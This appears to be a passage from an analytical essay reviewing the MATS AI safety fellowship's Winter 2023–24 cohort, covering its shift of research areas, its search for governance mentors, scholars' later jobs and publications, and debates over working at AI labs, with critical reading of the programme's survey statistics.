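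After the winter, Rocket and colleagues planned to reduce mechanistic interpretability and increase evals, scalable oversight and control. In the comments on their retrospective, MATS said that in Summer 2024 interpretability would fall from 44% to 35% of scholars' research, while oversight and control would rise from 17% to 27%. Evals and demonstrations would fall from 18% to 17%, despite the plan to increase evals. Interpretability would still be the largest area, partly because it remained the most popular among applicants and potential mentors.

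### The search for governance mentors

In the retrospective, MATS also announced that it would move into AI governance, the study of the laws, policies and institutions that could reduce risks from AI. It planned to start with at least two mentors in technical governance, where technical research supports policy.

Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, wanted a much larger shift towards governance. Akash argued that MATS chooses its mentors and scholars, so it could not treat their interest in technical work as a fixed fact about the field. Akash also thought policy work was more neglected, because AI companies can attract and pay technical talent more easily than governments can. Akash wanted MATS to move towards the balance at the ERA fellowship, a similar programme that planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance or technical governance.

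Ryan Kidd, one of the retrospective's authors, replied in the same discussion that willing mentors were scarce. MATS had approached seven people for Summer 2023, one of whom was interested, and had little success when it tried again for the winter. For the next two cohorts it approached 25 researchers and asked them to spread the word. Seven more expressed interest, and MATS had confirmed four governance mentors for Summer 2024. Kidd thought other fellowships were already using much of the available talent, and that some researchers might avoid MATS because of its ties to AI alignment and the Berkeley community around it.

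Akash accepted that governance mentors might be harder to find, and the numbers support Kidd's claim that MATS could not have matched ERA's balance immediately. But if MATS's reputation was putting people off, it could reduce part of the shortage itself. Kidd said MATS was considering programmes with weaker links to that community. By Summer 2026, according to MATS, two of the five tracks open to applicants were Policy & Strategy and Technical Governance. Governance had become an established part of the programme, though the list of tracks does not show how many places it received.

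### The advisory board

Rocket and colleagues hoped that the planned advisory board would improve the choice of mentors and make MATS accountable to more people. A version of the board was in place by Winter 2024–25. *MATS mentor selection* explains that advisors rated prospective mentors out of 10, and that MATS used cut-offs of 5 and 7 when choosing mentors and deciding how many scholars to give them. For neglected research areas, MATS paid special attention to advisors who specialised in them. When deciding how many places to give returning mentors, it also considered ratings from scholars and research managers.

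The new system did less for accountability. In a reply under the post, MATS said it was keeping the list of advisors private so that advisors could rate people honestly without fear of a backlash, although the post now names some of them. The advisors also do not make the final decision. A MATS job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, describes a manager who gathers evaluations from a selection committee, advisors and staff, then allocates support subject to approval from MATS's leaders.

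## What happened to the scholars afterwards

Ratings and grades show how promising the scholars seemed in the winter of 2024. A commenter on the Summer 2023 retrospective had already argued that such figures leave out most of what matters. The commenter thought that MATS has its impact through scholars' research and later careers, and that most of this impact probably comes from the best one to three pieces of research and the best one to five scholars. A donor would therefore care less about average ratings than about whether the research was good and whether the scholars went on to do important work.

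MATS agreed that a few scholars might account for most of the impact, and said it expected more impact from scholars' careers than from their research during the programme. Some mentors even play down results and encourage scholars to change direction often, to develop better judgement. But MATS thought a scholar's career was hard to assess until 3 to 12 months after the programme, and decided to report on careers separately. The reader suggested using research from the programme as an early sign, though an imperfect one, since a scholar might do well only because a mentor had handed over a project that was ready to start.

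Rocket and colleagues published their retrospective about two months after the Research Phase ended, so it contains very little about the scholars' careers. Most information about this cohort's next steps comes from a later MATS report on the scholars who stayed for the Extension Phase.

### The Extension Phase

The Extension Phase officially ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024 and had 36 scholars, up from 26 after the previous cohort. In May, MATS expected about 20 of them to work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers. According to MATS, about 16 did so, while four worked in Berkeley and 16 remotely. The remote scholars mainly cited visas and personal reasons. London suited many of the others because visitors can get a visa for up to six months of independent research there, whereas the United States usually limits visits to three months.

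MATS deliberately imposed little structure on the extension. Conference deadlines in late May served as milestones for many projects, and MATS staff helped scholars prepare their papers. Almost all the scholars said they had stayed because their research was only gathering pace when the ten weeks in Berkeley ended, and they were still far from publishable results. One of them, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time to explore independently and to work with other mentors' scholars.

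This freedom caused problems for some scholars, who felt isolated or struggled with motivation. In one case, new scholars were building on the research of a former scholar they didn't know, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. Nobody dropped out, but scholars were evenly split between falling short of their original goals, meeting them and exceeding them.

### Jobs five months later

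MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of the 36 scholars about five months after the extension ended. The results describe their situation in early December 2024.

| Situation | Share of respondents | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Working full-time on AI safety | 61% | 11 |
| Doing some safety-related work | 22% | 4 |
| Without employment | 17% | 3 |

Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were studying for a PhD. One had co-founded Decode Research, a new organisation focused on safety. The number who had found jobs at existing organisations is less clear. MATS reports in its summary that one respondent (6%) was at a technical safety organisation, but in the main text that three (about 17%) had found work at established organisations. The larger figure may include companies that do not specialise in safety.

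People "working on AI safety" therefore differ in how secure their work is. A PhD student has a post for several years, but an independent researcher usually depends on short grants. In a separate survey of 16 scholars near the end of the extension, most of those considering independent research worried about how stable it would be. If all six independent researchers worked full-time, they made up more than half of the 11 full-time safety workers.

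The group doing "some" safety work is also hard to interpret. One respondent was building skills in a job outside AI safety, and another scholar had joined a leading AI company in a role unrelated to safety. Yet MATS says only the 17% were not working on safety at all. If both of these people were among the 18, either they were doing safety work on the side or MATS counted them generously.

MATS saw the three scholars' unemployment as a partial failure to prepare them for life after the programme. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, and gaps in technical skill or research experience. It also pointed out that there are fewer safety jobs than people who want them. In response, it planned more career coaching and earlier help for scholars at risk of unemployment.

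### The scholars who did not reply

Half of the 36 extension scholars did not take part in the follow-up, and people with good news may have been more willing to reply. Eleven scholars are known to have been working full-time on AI safety. The true share was therefore between 31% (11 of 36) and 81% (29 of 36), depending on how many of the 18 who did not take part were also doing so.

Neither extreme is likely. If the missing scholars were half as likely as the respondents to have full-time safety work, the share would be about 46%. By the same method, unemployment could be between 8% and 58%, so the three known cases do not show how common it was.

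MATS says the findings closely matched staff observations and informal conversations with alumni. This is somewhat reassuring, but staff probably hear more from alumni who stayed in the field than from those who left.

The follow-up also left out the 27 scholars who did not join the Extension Phase. Thirteen of them had not applied, perhaps because they already had a job or a degree to return to, and others had applied without success. The share of the full cohort working full-time on AI safety could have been anywhere from 17% to 89%, depending on how many of the scholars whose situation is unknown were doing so.

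### Publications

About 75% of extension scholars had published their research in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or a codebase. MATS gives incompatible figures for how many had passed peer review. In its summary, it reports that conferences had accepted work from 57% of those who published, which would be about 43% of all extension scholars. In the main text, it reports that around 57% of the total cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper.

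The lower figure is more likely. If 14 of the 18 respondents had published something, that would be 78%, which MATS could reasonably have described as around 75%. If eight of those 14 had a paper accepted, that would round to 57%, which no whole number out of 18 or 36 does. This is only a reconstruction, but it suggests that a little under half of the respondents had a peer-reviewed paper by December.

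Even the lower figure would be a good result for people who had started their projects less than a year earlier. It cannot confirm the mentors' forecast that 77% of scholars could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, because MATS does not say which conferences accepted the papers or who the first authors were. It also does little to answer the objection to the Summer 2023 report, since a count of papers does not show whether any of them was important.

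### The dispute over jobs at AI companies

Before the follow-up, the debate about scholars' careers was mainly over where they should want to work. Ahead of a career fair during the winter programme, 23 scholars told MATS which organisations they most wanted to see there. The top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which are all scaling labs, the companies that train the largest AI models.

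Akash, the commenter who wanted MATS to do more governance work, found this striking and doubted that scaling labs were better places for most scholars than the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, the testing organisation METR, or new projects. Akash accepted that the labs had safety teams trying to make progress, and that joining one might sometimes be a scholar's best option.

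Ryan Kidd replied for MATS that the preference followed from the scholars' research, since many of them worked on interpretability, oversight or control, and scaling labs had some of the leading teams in these areas. He also thought that new organisations found it hard to raise money, and that more people in the field had come to believe the most useful alignment research would happen inside the labs. The survey was limited because it asked which organisations should attend a fair, not whether scholars would rather found their own.

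Neel Nanda, who had mentored ten of the winter scholars, also defended the labs, though only their safety teams, and acknowledged being biased as a Google DeepMind employee. Nanda agreed that it would be bad if scholars were joining teams that make AI more capable, but argued that whichever company builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, will need an excellent alignment team, and that some research requires direct access to the most advanced models. Nanda also expected new researchers to learn engineering faster at a lab, and was sceptical of inexperienced people founding organisations, because it is very hard to do well.

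Akash answered that most of these replies showed only that it could be good for MATS to train people for scaling labs, whereas Akash was asking whether this was the best use of the programme. Nanda's points about model access and engineering support working at a lab over working alone, but they do not show that one more applicant to a popular employer adds more than one more applicant to an organisation that struggles to hire.

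### What the motivation ratings can settle

Another worry was that scholars might want to work at scaling labs for money or status. MATS conceded that this was plausible for some of them, but cited mentors' ratings of how strongly each scholar was motivated by reducing the risks from AI. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of scholars scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant that a scholar was partly motivated but might change focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient.

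Another commenter objected that many of the mentors themselves worked at scaling labs or closely with them. People who had chosen that path were poorly placed to reassure anyone who thought it might be a mistake. MATS replied with a breakdown by type of mentor:

| | Mentors at scaling labs | Other mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of scholars' motivation | 7.3/10 | 8.0/10 |
| Scholars rated 6 or higher | 78% | 90% |

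Of the scholars who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a scaling lab, compared with 27% of those who scored 6 or higher. MATS suggested that mentors at labs probably both judged more strictly and had more scholars with weak motivation. The commenter found the second explanation much more likely.

The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each mentor scored only their own scholars. The numbers are also small. If mentors rated about 55 scholars, roughly eight scored 5 or lower, and 63% of those eight is five people. If both kinds of mentor had rated a few of the same scholars, MATS could have tested whether lab mentors were stricter.

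A better measure of motivation would still leave much of the disagreement unresolved, because a scholar can sincerely want to reduce the risks from AI and still be wrong about whether a scaling lab is a good place to do it. MATS also argued that it would prefer even people who moved into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, to care about safety, but that this benefit had to be weighed against the extra research skill MATS had given them. For the next cohort, it planned a workshop on safety culture at labs, because it took seriously the risk that young researchers' values might change once they worked there.

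### How many reached a scaling lab

Few of the scholars MATS followed up seem to have had this choice in the short term. MATS says that most extension scholars aimed to join a scaling lab, but it found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join one and did. Several tried and failed, and at least one was unemployed. The one scholar who did join a lab was not working on safety.

Other plans worked out a little better. Two scholars who had hoped to do a PhD were doing one, and another who had planned to start an organisation founded Decode Research. One scholar who had wanted a job at a safety organisation got one and said this probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. However, few scholars got exactly their first or second choice.

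At the end of the extension, at least 60% of the 16 scholars surveyed already worried about whether they had enough technical experience, and they mentioned leading labs that asked for three to five years of engineering work. By contrast, mentors thought 41% of scholars could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. The follow-up does not refute that forecast, because it took place before the year ended and did not cover most of the cohort. It may also have missed some of the most successful scholars, since anyone hired in the spring would have had little reason to join the Extension Phase.

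### Comparison with earlier alumni

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) covers alumni of the first four cohorts, whom MATS surveyed in early to mid-2024. They had left the programme between several months and about two years earlier, which gave them more time to settle into jobs.

| | First four cohorts | Winter 2023–24 extension scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 72 (46%) | 18 (50%) |
| Working on alignment or safety | 78% | 61% full-time, 22% partly |
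| Doing independent research | 29% | 33% |
| Published in some form | 68% | about 75% |

The two groups look similar, but the first four cohorts included people who had not stayed for an extension, and the two groups were asked different questions. The 78% would fall to about 36% if none of the alumni who did not respond worked on alignment, and rise to about 90% if all of them did.

The 78% also combines the 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control with the 29% doing independent research. The survey does not show how many had joined scaling labs. When a reader asked, MATS said that safety staff at the labs had generally chosen the alignment category and that it was separately researching where each person worked.

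MATS first reported that 7% of respondents, or five people, were working on AI capabilities, but later corrected this to one person out of 72, or 1.4%. Two of the five had not completed the programme before the winter cohort and did not belong in the analysis, and two more had answered too late for the main data. Including the two late replies would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because it had left out other late replies.

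The category is loose, which matters more than the correction. Of the three eligible people, two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at a start-up incubator for companies meant to improve AI safety. Someone worried about alumni speeding up AI development would probably not count the third person, but might want to know about lab employees who had chosen only the alignment category.

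### What alumni thought MATS had changed

In the alumni survey, MATS also asked what the programme had contributed. Of those who had published, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak answer, and MATS does not say how many people chose it. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication's quality much higher. Among alumni who had got past a first job interview, 49% said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise.

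A few new organisations are the strongest answer to the objection about averages. One alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought that Cadenza probably would not exist either. A founder of Timaeus guessed that MATS had brought Timaeus's research programme forward by more than a year. These are the founders' own opinions, but if one or two of them are right, these cases could matter more than the employment rate. Decode Research is the comparable case from the winter cohort, though MATS does not say whether it would have existed without the programme.

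MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had made any outcome worse. Many said no, but some described drawbacks. One would probably have spent more time learning to code without the programme, and another thought that staying in a machine learning job would have made them a better engineer. A PhD student had slightly damaged their relationship with a supervisor by leaving to do unrelated work. One person found the experience slightly negative overall because it left them feeling that they did not belong in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement. MATS did not say how common such comments were.

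### The record up to 2026

By 2026, MATS was saying that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked on AI safety or security. This is close to the 78% from the 2024 survey, but "safety or security" covers more than alignment research, so the two figures do not show whether alumni had become more likely to stay in the field.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 106 of them. The analysis is unsigned, but it probably comes from MATS, because its stated purpose is to help plan the autumn 2026 cohort. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

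Some of the employment figures are hard to believe. The combined percentages for each cohort imply that about 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab (also called a scaling lab). In the most recent cohort, all 18 people supposedly worked at a frontier lab, and 94% also worked at a safety organisation. Some people could reasonably count in both categories, but not nearly this many. The written conclusions give lower figures for safety organisations, from 50% to over 80% depending on the cohort. Until someone explains the difference, these figures are not good evidence that scholars who didn't join a lab in 2024 joined one later.

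The analysis also wrongly concludes that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials when asked how MATS had helped them. In its table, the most common answer, given by 32 respondents, was that MATS had increased their research or technical skill. Thirty said that it had strengthened their CV, and 24 said that it had given them professional connections.

All ten respondents from the winter cohort had published something since MATS, and nine had received funding. In December 2024, only about three-quarters of the extension scholars in the follow-up had published. Slower projects may have been published since then, or these ten may have been the scholars with the most to report.
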